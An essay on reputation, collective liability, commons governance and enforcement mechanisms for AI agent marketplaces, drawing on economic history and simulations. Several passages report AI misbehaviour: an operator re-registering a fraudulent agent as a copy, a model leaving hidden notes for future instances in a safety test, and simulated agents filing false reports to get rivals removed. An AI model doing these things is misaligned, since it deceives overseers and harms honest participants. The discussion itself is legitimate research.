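Charging for names also charges honest newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when names are free. In its model, players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. After each round, a fixed share of them leaves and the same number of new players arrives. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from a cheat who has just changed names.

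If everyone threatened to cheat forever after a single breach, the first mistake would end all cooperation, as with contagion among traders. A sturdier arrangement lets veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, while newcomers cooperate anyway. A veteran who cheats when the rules don't allow it has to take a new name and be treated as a newcomer again.

Suppose a fifth of the players leave each round, so each has a 0.8 chance of playing another round. The payoffs differ from those in the game above, but cheating still gains a player 1. To deter cheating, a newcomer's first round must then be worth at least 1.25 less than a veteran's round. This equals the minimum for c, because dues work like a fee for a name, except that newcomers are treated badly instead of paying money.

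To create that gap, veterans have to cheat newcomers in about 69 per cent of their meetings. The newcomer loses 2 each time and the veteran gains only 1, so the population earns about 11 per cent less than it would under full cooperation. If only a tenth of the players leave each round, the loss is about 5 per cent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

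An entry fee in money wastes less, because somebody else receives it. But the same fee is a heavy burden for one player and trivial for another. In one of their examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich players than to the poor ones. A fee would have to be about 111 to deter the rich from buying new names. The poor can expect to earn at most 10 in total, so they would never join. A single fee for AI agents would have the same problem, because their principals could range from a bank to a person who wants help with shopping.

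The language models in the *CoopEval* experiment favoured newcomers over partners who had just cooperated. Among such agents, even one with a good record might gain from taking a new name, so a marketplace would probably have to impose dues on newcomers itself.

### One actor with many names

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many actors to gain votes, reputation or fresh starts. Ford and Strauss (2008) give the examples of a spammer who opens another free email account after a ban and someone who stuffs an online ballot box. They blame how disposable such accounts are, not anonymity itself.

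The fresh-name condition gives little protection against Sybil attacks, in which one actor uses many names at once. Suppose an agent buys 50 extra names at 1.25 each, sells to itself under all of them and leaves itself 50 good reviews. The names cost 62.5, which is far too much to spend on an ordinary cheat worth 1, but little if the reviews win a contract from which the agent can steal 1,000. Sybil attacks would undermine collective liability too, because a group of 1,200 members who are all the same actor has only one actor's money.

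One defence is to limit each person to one name. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one pseudonym for them in each online setting. It signs the pseudonym in encrypted form, so it never learns which one the person uses. These identifiers are optional, but in equilibrium everyone takes one, because players cheat anyone without one. Ford and Strauss suggest "pseudonym parties", in-person events that help ensure each person gets only one online persona.

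These schemes count people who show up in person, which an agent cannot do. The name would therefore have to belong to the agent's principal, who would answer for every copy. This is simpler for individuals than for companies, because a company can set up subsidiaries and claim a name for each.

### Towns that answered for their merchants

Medieval merchants had a similar problem. There were no photographs, forged documents were common and most commoners had no surname, so a stranger who wanted credit could lie about who he was. In *The Birth of Impersonal Exchange* (2006), Greif argues that a "community responsibility system" let strangers trade on credit anyway. His longer treatment, *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, gives the model and the documents.

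Suppose a merchant from Lucca borrows 100 in Florence and goes home without repaying. The system was meant to work as follows.

1. The lender complains to a court in Florence.
2. The court checks the complaint, impounds the goods of every Lucchese merchant in the city and demands compensation from Lucca.
3. Lucca's court makes its own check, pays Florence, and charges the borrower for the debt and the costs of the dispute.
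4. The Florentine court pays the lender and releases the goods.

If Lucca refuses, trade between the two cities stops. Even if Lucca's court cares only about its own merchants, it will not protect a man who owes 100 if that means losing future trade with Florence worth 1,000 to them. The system also deals with a merchant on his last trip before retirement. He has no future trade to lose, but his city does, and it can still make him pay.

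The lender needed to know only the borrower's name and city, not his history. Merchants from the same city travelled and lodged together and witnessed one another's contracts, so falsely claiming to belong to a city was risky. Starting again in a new city was also hard, because Genoa granted citizenship only after three years and Venice required at least ten years of tax payments. The fresh-name condition was therefore easy to meet.

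By 1256, charters regulated such seizures in towns that held 65 per cent of England's urban population. Of the 44 surviving commercial treaties that Florence made before 1300, 33 refer to the system. The threat was real, and records for Florence alone show 36 disputes, seizures or stoppages of trade from 1280 to 1298. Innocent people bore some of the losses, and students in Bologna asked for immunity from seizure as early as 1155.

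Greif found no evidence that the system covered relationships in which one side had wide discretion, such as those between merchants and their agents. It applied to obligations a court could easily check, such as debts. Much of the work people give AI agents involves discretion, so the medieval precedent may apply only to the AI agents' simpler dealings.

Edwards and Ogilvie dispute Greif's claim that the Champagne fairs ran on this system. He wrote that the fair authorities gave up legal rights over visiting merchants and left them to the laws of their own communities. They reply that visitors had been subject to the public courts for 60 years before any group appointed a consul, an official who represented merchants from one place. Only the Italians and Provençals ever appointed consuls, who could judge only disputes within their own group. The Flemish, among the most important traders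 at the fairs, had no such jurisdiction.

This objection is strong for Champagne, but it does not apply to the treaties between Italian cities. Even there, each city had courts that could seize goods and punish citizens within its own territory, so the system was not stateless. The Italian cities are better evidence that several authorities with no effective superior can enforce contracts across their borders than that traders can do without authorities.

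### Why the system declined

Greif thinks the system undermined itself. It helped trade and towns grow, and in larger towns it became harder to know who was a member. People who lived just outside English towns could pose as townsmen, cheat a foreign merchant and go home, outside the town court's jurisdiction.

A case at the fair of St Ives in 1275 shows how confused questions of membership could become. The court held merchants from Leicester liable for the debt of Thomas Coventry, and they swore that he had never been a member of their community. Coventry then appeared at the fair, admitted that he came from Leicester and sued his accusers for the damage to his reputation. The accusers replied that they were Londoners, whom the court could not try under this system.

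English merchants could register a debt with the royal chancery instead of relying on a debtor's town, and registrations rose from one in 1257 to 43 in 1271. This suggests that some merchants had begun to distrust the older method, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. Treaties offer better evidence for Italy. Between 1254 and 1298, Florence made at least 12 agreements that let other cities detain merchants who had fled to avoid paying.

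Greif attributes the system's decline only partly to false membership. Rich merchants also had little to gain from the system and a lot to lose, because they could get credit on their own reputations and had goods abroad that foreign courts might seize. In 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and most of the cities of Tuscany and Lombardy agreed to abolish it. England had abolished it for debts in 1275, before it had a good replacement, and admitted in a statute of 1283 that merchants who had lent money were now poorer because they had no quick way to recover it.

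Growth did not make collective liability unworkable in every setting. More than a third of the London mayor's surviving letters on economic matters from 1360–70 still reflect the system. *Hunting for Hollanders* (Zuijderduijn, 2026) describes how creditors in the late-medieval Low Countries used it to collect public debts. They employed a Carthusian monk who travelled around the Lower Rhine looking for people from Holland whose goods he could seize. He often succeeded, and the practice lasted into the early modern period.

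A company that deploys AI agents could take the role of the town. If one of its agents cheated, other traders could refuse to deal with any of them until the company paid. Digital signatures would make membership much harder to fake than it was in 1275. But a dishonest operator whose company gets a bad reputation may be able to set up a new one in a few days, which a medieval merchant could not do with a town like Florence.

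### A cheating agent and its copy

Suppose an agent called Alder sells translations on a marketplace. It takes $500 from a buyer and delivers gibberish. The operator then copies Alder, registers the copy as Birch and deletes the original.

If the marketplace bans Alder, the operator loses only the price of registering Birch. The buyer can't have Alder shut down because it is already gone, and Birch, which has the same instructions and training, will probably cheat too. The marketplace could ban every agent that runs on the same language model. That would stop Birch, but it would also exclude other users' honest agents, and the operator could switch to another model. A claim for $500 against the operator avoids these problems because it doesn't matter which copy acted or what its name was. But the claim works only if the buyer can find the operator and someone can make the operator pay.

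Now suppose the operator made the copy before the fraud. Birch took no part in the fraud and has no memory of it, so holding Alder's record against Birch may seem unfair. For deterrence, though, who profits from the two agents matters more than whether they are the same agent. If the same operator collects Birch's profits, letting Birch start with a clean record gives the operator a clean start too.

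Threats against an agent itself are weak if it expects its operator to delete it after the job, because its δ is then 0, like the merchant's on his last trip. It might still be deterred if it cared about its successors. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, report that in a safety test Anthropic's model Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. This suggests that a model may act with later instances in mind, but not that it would give up a profitable fraud to protect their reputation.

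### A corporation around the agent

Medieval merchants also came to trade through firms. Boerner and Ritschl argue in *The Economic History of Sovereignty* that communal liability had encouraged individual merchants to take too many risks and that firms reduced this problem. A recent proposal would use a type of firm to give AI agents a lasting identity.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links each action by an AI to a human principal. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the right one. They think the law needs both, because a principal may be abroad, bankrupt or unable to foresee what an agent will do. They compare thin identity alone to a legal system that could sue Walmart when an employee murdered people but could take no action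 against the employee.

Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The law would treat an action as the corporation's only if it carried the corporation's secure digital certificate. The owners would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs.

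Thin identity follows because anyone who receives a certified promise can trace it to the owners. Thick identity is supposed to emerge over time. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the corporation holds both. A managing AI therefore has reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might waste the assets or expose the corporation to lawsuits. If managers choose badly, their corporation runs out of resources and closes.

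If Alder and Birch both traded under one A-corp's certificate, the buyer could sue the corporation whichever of them was still running. But if the operator moved Birch to a new A-corp, the fresh name would cost whatever it took to set up the new corporation, plus any assets left in the old one. If the old one held only $50, a $500 fraud would still pay, unless a court also held the human owners responsible. Arbel and colleagues would allow that where owners could reasonably have prevented the harm. Otherwise, an A-corp could be easy to abandon unless it had to hold a minimum amount of capital.

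The claim about thick identity is a prediction that depends on AIs wanting to keep resources for later. An AI with a single short task might spend everything the corporation owns, leaving nothing to pay the corporation's victims. Badly run corporations could also do a lot of harm before they went out of business.

This still requires a state. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption won't be enough, and want governments to require it at points that agents can't easily avoid, such as access to US markets and to computing power. Courts would also have to recognise the corporations and enforce judgments against them.

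### What a copy inherits

The proposal places all running copies, however many there are, under one fixed legal entity. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, instead ask what rights and duties each copy should have. They simulated a market in which eight customers posted 64 route-planning tasks. Sixteen providers each had one exact copy of their planning software, and they all competed for four computing slots. The researchers ran the same market under three sets of rules.

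| A copy counts as | Participants | Who owes the work | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new supplier | 40 | Whoever takes the task | The same supplier |
| Licensed capacity | 24, plus 64 temporary workers without accounts | The temporary worker | The original owner |
| An heir | 40 | The original and its copy jointly | Whichever of them does the work |

The software did the same work in all three runs, with the same routes and completion times. No one could have told from the technical logs alone who owed what to whom. That depended entirely on the rules, so a marketplace would have to set them in advance.

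Each set of rules would treat a fraud differently. If copies are new suppliers, Birch starts with a clean record and owes nothing. If they are licensed capacity, the owner remains in the market under the same name, but the duty to do the work belongs to a temporary worker that has no money and soon disappears. The simulated customers had some protection because payment depended on successful work, but a customer with a larger loss would need a claim against the owner.

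If copies are treated as heirs, Birch takes on Alder's standing commitment to do the work, so deleting Alder does not cancel it. But Birch does not inherit Alder's balance, so an operator could leave Birch with duties and no money to meet them. In the simulation, every task succeeded and providers started with empty accounts, so neither problem arose. Gurney and Morstatter say their results have no bearing on incentives or efficiency. The results show that software can carry out all three sets of rules, but not which set would keep agents honest.

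### Registries and who has to join them

An identity registry could record who is responsible for an agent and which agents are copies of the same one. Reid and colleagues judged such infrastructure largely immature. Organisations join it voluntarily, because nobody in an open environment can require every agent to register. A card network has more leverage, because it could refuse payments from agents that don't identify themselves.

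In 2024, Alan Chan and others proposed that AI systems carry IDs. Arbel and colleagues cite the proposal as the kind of measure that could provide thin identity but not thick identity.

Registration could be voluntary if enough traders refused to deal with unregistered agents. In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, players similarly refuse to trust anyone without a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. Such a refusal, like a boycott, depends on what traders expect each other to do. If most traders accept unregistered agents, an honest operator has little reason to pay for registration, and a trader who insists on it will lose business.

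The registry would also have to check the principal, which takes more work than giving an agent a number. If it instead issued a new name to any software that paid a $5 fee, then with δ at 0.8 the fee would deter an operator only from frauds worth up to $4.

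## Property rules, monitoring and graduated penalties

A registry can record who answers for an agent, but traders also need rules about what each agent may use. Among people, property rules serve this purpose. They cover the rights to use a resource, to exclude others from it, and to transfer either of these rights by sale, lease or gift. Different people can hold these rights over the same resource. A tenant, for example, can live in a flat and keep strangers out but cannot sell it.

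### Rights in pasture and water

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied how communities divide these rights over common-pool resources, such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. It is hard to keep people away from such resources, and whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else. Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that users would ruin them unless a government took control or somebody divided them into private plots.

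In Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss Alps, families own their fields privately but share the summer pasture. Under a law of 1483, an outsider who bought land in the village got no right to use the pasture. A rule of 1517 let each citizen send only as many cows to the pasture as he could feed through the winter. Tobias Haller and colleagues confirm in a comparative volume that Swiss commoners' organisations have managed pastures and forests for several centuries.

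Farmers in Alicante, on the dry Spanish coast, traded time on the canal separately from land, using scrip in amounts from one hour down to 20 seconds. After they built a dam in 1594, holders of the older water rights could sell only to people who owned land in the irrigated district.

### How farmers in Valencia share water

Eighty-four farmers who shared two canals near Valencia met in a monastery in 1435 to approve written rules. The rules covered who could take water, who would maintain the canals and what fines offenders would pay. Farmers in the region have kept meeting to revise such rules ever since.

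When water is low, as it usually is, it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. Each farmer opens his gate when the water arrives and takes what his crops need. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round.

Ostrom found eight features that Valencia shared with other long-lived systems in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines. She called them design principles, but she described the list as speculative and did not claim that all eight were necessary.

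| Principle | How it works in Valencia |
|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends | Only land long classed as irrigated has a regular right to water |
| Rules fit local conditions, and burdens match benefits | Different procedures apply in abundance, low water and drought, and those who get more water pay more of the fees |
| Most users can help change the rules | Farmers on each canal meet to revise rules and elect officials |
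| Monitors are users or answer to users | Guards patrol the canals under an elected official, who must farm land there himself |
| Penalties are graduated | Fines depend on the gravity of the offence and the circumstances |
| Disputes are quick and cheap to settle | A water court meets every Thursday outside the cathedral, without lawyers, and decides at once |
| Governments let users organise themselves | The farmers kept their autonomy under a series of Spanish regimes |
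| Large systems have several layers | Each canal runs itself, and the heads of seven canals meet to coordinate |

The seventh principle limits what we can learn from Valencia about life without a state. The farmers enforced the water rules themselves from day to day, but they lived in a kingdom that could have interfered and mostly chose not to.

### Why small fines could be enough

Books of fines survive from 1443 and 1486 for Castellón, a nearby district with similar institutions. Guards and farmers brought 441 successful charges in 1443 and 499 in 1486. About 42 per cent were for taking water illegally. The official fines were high, but officials usually charged only a few pennies, even though stealing water in a dry spell could save a whole crop.

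Ostrom estimated how often farmers stole water. Roughly 1,000 households each had a turn about every two weeks, which gave them about 25,000 chances a year to steal. The books record about 200 thefts a year, or 0.8 per cent. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only 3.2 per cent. The rate must have been higher on the days when theft was tempting, because a farmer has little reason to steal when his crops are doing well.

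A fine of a few pennies could not have made theft unprofitable. Ostrom's explanation draws on Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers, many of whom pay willingly if confident that others are paying too. On this view, the guards mainly reassured an honest farmer that his neighbours weren't cheating. A harsh fine might have turned a usually honest man against the system if he had broken a rule in desperation.

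Monitoring also took little effort. The farmer next in line waited near the gate and could see whether the farmer ahead ran over his time. He had a selfish reason to watch, which helps with the second-order free-rider problem that makes boycotts fragile.

In Castellón an accuser received a third of the fine, so he could profit from a false charge if the court believed it. In 1486 one man accused others of theft five times and faced 13 such accusations himself. Ten of these 18 disputes were between members of two families. Such feuds were rare in the records, perhaps because guards and neighbours could usually say what had happened.

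The Japanese villages Ostrom describes had penalties that rose more clearly with repetition. Patrols guarded the common forests and meadows outside the harvest season. For an occasional offence, a patrolman might simply demand some cash and sake. The village also kept the illegal harvest and held the offender's tools and horse until he paid a fine. The fine ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on the offence and how willing he was to make amends. The last resorts were ostracism and banishment.

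Small penalties also allowed for the possibility that the rule was wrong. A patrolman in the village of Hirano once caught thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the headman had set the day too late. As punishment, they had to donate to the village school.

### A fishery that could not keep newcomers out

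*Governing the Commons* also covers failures, including an inshore fishery in Sri Lanka. The fishers took turns at the good spots, which gave everyone a fair chance at a good catch. They also had a rule to keep newcomers out but could not enforce it, and their profits steadily fell.

Suppose the fishery yields a catch worth $10,000 a year and each net costs $100 to run. With 20 nets, each earns $500, for a profit of $400. With 100 nets, each earns $100 and makes no profit. The rotation is equally fair in both cases, so fairness among the members does not protect their income if anyone can join. Agents that share a resource would have this problem whenever an operator can add copies and claim a share for each.

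Sri Lanka's central government also ran irrigation systems, but farmers were reluctant to put time and effort into them. In one large system, a project that organised farmers from the ground up reversed this. The fishery failed because the fishers had no way to limit who joined, even though their rules were workable, while the irrigation systems failed because the farmers had little say in the rules.

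### What 77 later cases show

Ostrom chose her cases because they had lasted, so those cases alone could not show that the principles made them last. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) drew 77 cases, including failures, from 91 later studies and recorded which principles each case met. They split three of the principles in two. Many cases lacked information on some principles, so the totals in the table differ.

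| Condition | Successes that met it | Failures that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Burdens match benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Disputes are quick and cheap to settle | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
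| Graduated penalties | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Governments let users organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Several layers of organisation | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every principle was more common among the successes, although the result for layers of organisation just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Success was most strongly associated with accountable monitors. It was less strongly associated with graduated penalties, perhaps because some communities had them only on paper. All three forest communities in a study in Maharashtra, India, formally had graduated penalties, but only the successful one applied them strictly.

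These are correlations, which can mislead about causes. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, and suggested that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Researchers may also look harder for good institutions in a community that is doing well, and Cox and colleagues followed the original researchers' judgements when their own impressions differed.

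Some critics doubt that formal penalties are always needed. Frances Cleaver found that people in the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus about water, and relied on ties of family, church and shared labour. Others object that fixed boundaries suit farmers better than herders, since groups in the Sahel use overlapping pastures and negotiate access as they go. Both objections seem fair for people who know each other well. Agents that meet as strangers have no such ties, so they probably need formal penalties and fixed boundaries more.

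### Mining claims in the gold camps

Members of the successful communities Ostrom studied expected their grandchildren to farm the same land. In the California gold rush, property rules had to work among strangers who might leave within weeks.

James Marshall found gold at Coloma in January 1848. Less than three weeks later the American military commander, apparently unaware of the find, abolished Mexican mining law in California without replacing it. Tens of thousands of people arrived to dig, but the federal government had no officials to regulate mines on public land, and Congress passed no mining law until 1866.

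At first, miners followed the custom that a tool left in a hole meant someone was still working there. From 1849, the miners in an area would meet and adopt a written code for their district. Karen Clay and Gavin Wright, in their chapter of Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012), examine 52 codes from 1850 to 1852. All 52 limited the size of a claim, 47 limited how many a miner could hold, and 42 required him to keep working it. Thirty-six allowed him to sell or transfer it, and 24 had a procedure for disputes.

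The economist John Umbeck saw the codes as agreements to give up violence in return for exclusive rights. Much of the record supports him. The codes kept violence down, so miners could spend most of their energy on mining. They varied sensibly with local conditions, and the miners' customs later became the basis of federal mining law.

Clay and Wright accept that the codes limited violence but deny that claims were secure. If a miner stopped working his claim, another could "jump" it by taking it over, and jumping was the most common way to acquire a claim. The codes protected jumpers as well as holders. *Order Without Law*, their earlier paper making this argument, describes "chronic insecurity and litigation".

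They attribute this to the miners' search for rich deposits. Most claims were poor, and a miner usually left one once he found that out. Anyone who mined in the district could normally vote at its meetings, whether or not he held a claim. Newcomers would hardly have voted to let the first arrivals keep the whole district, and a claim holder knew he might soon be looking for a new claim himself.

Of the three rights, a miner had the right to use his claim, usually the right to sell it, and the right to keep others off while he worked it, but not while he prospected elsewhere. Umbeck is right that the rules replaced fighting, but they gave nobody lasting possession, as Clay and Wright argue. To judge how insecure claims were in practice, we would need to know how often hard-working miners lost them to jumpers, which a count of clauses doesn't measure.

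The camps were also stateless only briefly. By April 1850 California had a legislature, which imposed a monthly tax of $20 on foreign miners, and judges who heard mining disputes applied the miners' customs. Nearly all surviving codes therefore come from a period when a losing party could turn to a court.

A rule that a claim lapses when its holder stops using it might suit short-lived AI agents, because nobody has to know an agent's history to apply it. But miners proved they were using a claim by digging, which is hard work, while a program can look busy with almost no computation. Even the miners argued repeatedly about what counted as work and whether illness or a lack of water excused stopping.

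### Testing commons rules on language models

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues simulated a fishery in which language model agents shared a lake and could ruin it by overfishing. In 2025, Piedrahita and colleagues let agents punish one another in a public goods game and found that reasoning models cooperated less. These experiments mostly measured how models behaved under fixed rules. Later work, such as *CoopEval*, compared different rules. Ye and Steinhardt's *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026) tested what happens when agents can misuse the enforcement system.

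They ran three simulations, each lasting up to 15 rounds.

| Setting | What agents do | What they earn | Where the rules come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Post advertisements for a product | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbots | Compete in pairs to answer the same request | A point for winning most of five votes | OpenAI's usage policies |
| Fishery | Choose how many fish to take, up to 100 | The fish they catch | A United Nations fishing code |

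The first two settings had 16 to 64 agents, and the fishery had 4 to 20. The lake starts with 3,000 fish, and under the simulation's formula at most 225 can grow back in a round. Twenty agents could therefore take about 11 each per round indefinitely. If they all took the maximum of 100 each, they would wipe out the stock in the second round.

Half the agents in each population were good and half were bad. In the main version, the researchers trained the bad agents on harmful advice and insecure code that had nothing to do with advertising, chatbots or fishing, and the good ones on sound advice and secure code. In other versions, they instead prompted the bad agents to win at all costs, in some cases also suggesting that they misuse the reporting system.

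All agents received the rules and could report others for breaking them. In the simplest arrangement, the platform removed an agent after a single report, and that agent earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

### False reports against rivals

The bad agents broke the rules much more often than the good ones. On social media and in the chatbot contest, they also filed a much higher share of false reports, and the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. One bad agent wrote that it would report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Nobody had trained these agents to use reports this way. A second model trained on the same data behaved similarly.

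In the fishery, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. A rival advertiser takes votes whether or not it is honest, so an agent gains by removing any rival. A fisher who takes too much reduces the stock everyone depends on, so even a selfish agent gains most by reporting the real offenders.

The explanation is plausible, but another difference may have contributed. Agents in the fishery could see how many fish every other agent had caught, so overfishing was easy to identify. In the chatbot contest, an agent saw only its last opponent's answer and had to judge whether it broke a rule. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers' judge found violations by about 55 per cent of agents in the samples they examined from both settings, so a random accusation would have been about equally likely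 to be true in either.

The shared stock also did not keep every agent honest. Bad agents that were only prompted to win aggressively filed far more false reports in the fishery than the specially trained ones had. Reports then led to the removal of most of the agents within three rounds.

The count of false reports is probably somewhat too high, because the language model that judged who had broken the rules missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that a stronger model found. Some reports counted as false were therefore true. But the same model judged the good agents, and the gap between the two groups remains.

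The boycott calculation left out false accusations, which are a different problem from a lack of news. If the platform acts on every accusation, including false ones, an honest agent risks removal however well it behaves, so it has less to gain from honesty.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. The scores below measure how well each one removed violators while sparing agents that kept the rules. Higher is better, and removing agents at random would score 1. The first three score columns are for the specially trained bad agents. The last is each mechanism's worst score across 12 conditions (the three settings, each with four kinds of bad agent).

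| Mechanism | What happens after a report | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The platform removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | A small language model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | As in Checked, but a rejected report removes the accuser | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | The accuser's record affects whether anyone checks | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
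| EscRepVote | As in RepVote, but each false report costs more than the last | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Backfire scored best in five of the 12 conditions, more than any other mechanism. All five involved agents that the researchers had encouraged to misuse reports, and these agents soon got themselves removed. But Backfire punished an honest mistake as severely as repeated lying, and it did worse than chance among the specially trained chatbots. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 conditions. A platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agents it will face would do best to choose EscRepVote.

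### Working out an accuser's credibility

RepVote and EscRepVote both give each agent a credibility score based on its past reports:

**credibility = (2 + true reports) / (3 + true reports + penalty)**

A new agent has no reports, so its credibility is 2/3. When an agent reports another, the reporting agent's credibility is added to a total against the accused. The verifier investigates once that total reaches 2/3, so a single report from a new agent is enough.

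Suppose an agent has filed four true reports and two false ones. Under RepVote, each false report adds 1 to the penalty. Under EscRepVote, the first adds k, the second 2k, the third 3k and so on. The researchers set k at 3, so the two false reports add 9 in total, compared with 2 under RepVote.

| Mechanism | Penalty | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| RepVote | 1 + 1 = 2 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| EscRepVote | 3 + 6 = 9 | 6/16 = 0.375 |

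With equal weights, an agent that lies a third of the time is as credible as a newcomer, and each of its accusations still triggers a check. With escalating penalties, a single accusation from it no longer triggers a check, and it would need 18 true reports instead of four to make up for the two false ones.

The difference grows with time. An agent that files 300 reports could make 100 of them false under RepVote and still be at least as credible as a newcomer, compared with only nine under EscRepVote.

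All of this depends on agents keeping their names, as the simulations required. Otherwise, an agent whose credibility had fallen to 0.375 could return to 0.67 by opening a new account.

### What the platform supplied

The agents in these experiments watched one another, much as the farmers of Valencia did, but they did not govern themselves. Ye and Steinhardt wrote the rules. The platform kept the records, ran the verifier and removed offenders, and no agent could refuse to leave. In Reid and colleagues' terms, this is federated governance, not an open environment. The results show how a platform can use reports from its members without letting liars control it, but they don't show that agents could manage without the platform.

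The verifier was a very small model, chosen because it needed little enough compute to run on many reports. It had access to agents' actions but not their reasoning. Ye and Steinhardt did not test attacks on the verifier, such as a post written to fool it. A bad agent that could fool the verifier might escape removal or get honest agents removed, regardless of its own credibility.

### Penalties for the false accuser and for the rule-breaker

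Penalties in EscRepVote, like Ostrom's graduated penalties, start low and rise with repetition. But in the Japanese villages the penalty rose for people who broke the forest rules, whereas in EscRepVote it rises for agents that make false accusations. Those agents lose influence but keep their place, while an agent that breaks the main rules loses everything the first time the verifier confirms a violation. The experiments are therefore good evidence for escalating penalties against false accusers, but they do not test Ostrom's principle for rule-breakers.

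Immediate removal is especially harmful when the enforcer makes mistakes. If each honest agent had a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly removed in each round, 54 per cent of them would be gone after 15 rounds. A small fine or short suspension for a first offence would let most of them continue. Ye and Steinhardt suggest testing temporary suspension and reduced visibility, and note that milder penalties would also deter less.

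Fines in Castellón could be small because an offender would be farming beside the same neighbours the next year, and his offence would be on record. An AI agent that will finish its job before a suspension ends has much less reason to care about a mild first penalty.

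## Choosing among authorities, and what happens when they grow

Members can also penalise an authority by leaving it for another or for none, which social scientists call exit. The agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations could not do this, because each population had only one platform. Where people can choose among several towns, chieftains or platforms, each one risks losing members if it treats them badly.

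### How the threat of leaving is supposed to work

Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren made this argument about American cities in 1961. In a metropolitan area with many separate towns, residents can compare each town's services with its taxes and move to the town they prefer. A town that wastes money should therefore lose taxpayers.

A city can also change who supplies its services without its residents moving. After Lakewood was founded in 1954, it and other new cities bought services from Los Angeles County. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty. A city that disliked the price could run its own force instead.

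The threat of leaving restrains an authority less when moving costs more. Suppose a town charges $300 a year for policing that a neighbouring town provides equally well for $200. A resident who expects to stay ten years would save $1,000 by moving, but if moving costs $5,000, he will stay. The town could overcharge him by almost $500 a year before he had reason to leave.

The 1961 article also limited the argument to services whose effects stay inside a town's boundaries, since residents can't escape smog, for example, by moving to the next suburb. In 1972, Vincent Ostrom restated that an efficient polycentric system needs units that match the scale of the problems they handle, cooperate where that benefits them all, and have some way to settle their conflicts. He admitted that the 1961 article had seriously neglected the general rules such a system depends on and the question of who enforces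 them.

He added that people need to be free to set up new authorities, because a right to leave is worth little when every alternative is just as bad. He also said that no single set of decision-makers can be allowed to dominate all the others, a condition that medieval Iceland failed to meet.

### Small and large police forces

In the 1970s many American reformers wanted to merge small suburban police forces into large ones, which they expected to be cheaper and better. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) summarises a series of studies that tested this expectation by surveying similar neighbourhoods under forces of different sizes. Elinor Ostrom later wrote *Governing the Commons*.

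The first study was in Indianapolis. Three towns of 12,000 to 16,000 people each had their own police force of 18 to 25 officers. Each town was next to a similar neighbourhood patrolled by the city's force of more than 1,100 officers. All six areas were white and middle class. Residents under the city force were victims of crime more often, received help less often and reported slower responses.

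Residents of the towns got better policing but paid more for it, so the small forces were not clearly more efficient. The towns spent an average of $12.76 per resident, while the city spent an estimated $10.72 in the matching neighbourhoods.

Researchers in Grand Rapids and Nashville also found that residents preferred the smaller forces. Both kinds of force stopped people at almost the same rate, so leniency does not explain the preference.

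A larger study in St. Louis covered 44 neighbourhoods. The table shows the percentage of neighbourhoods that did better than average on four of its measures.

| Measure | 10 officers or fewer | 11 to 76 officers | 436 or 2,200 officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer residents were victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
| More residents said police respond very rapidly | 33% | 79% | 9% |
| More residents rated the police outstanding | 44% | 67% | 9% |
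| Fewer residents knew someone the police had mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |

Medium-sized forces did best on two of these measures, and the largest forces did best on mistreatment. The results count against merging all the forces into one, but they don't show that smaller is always better.

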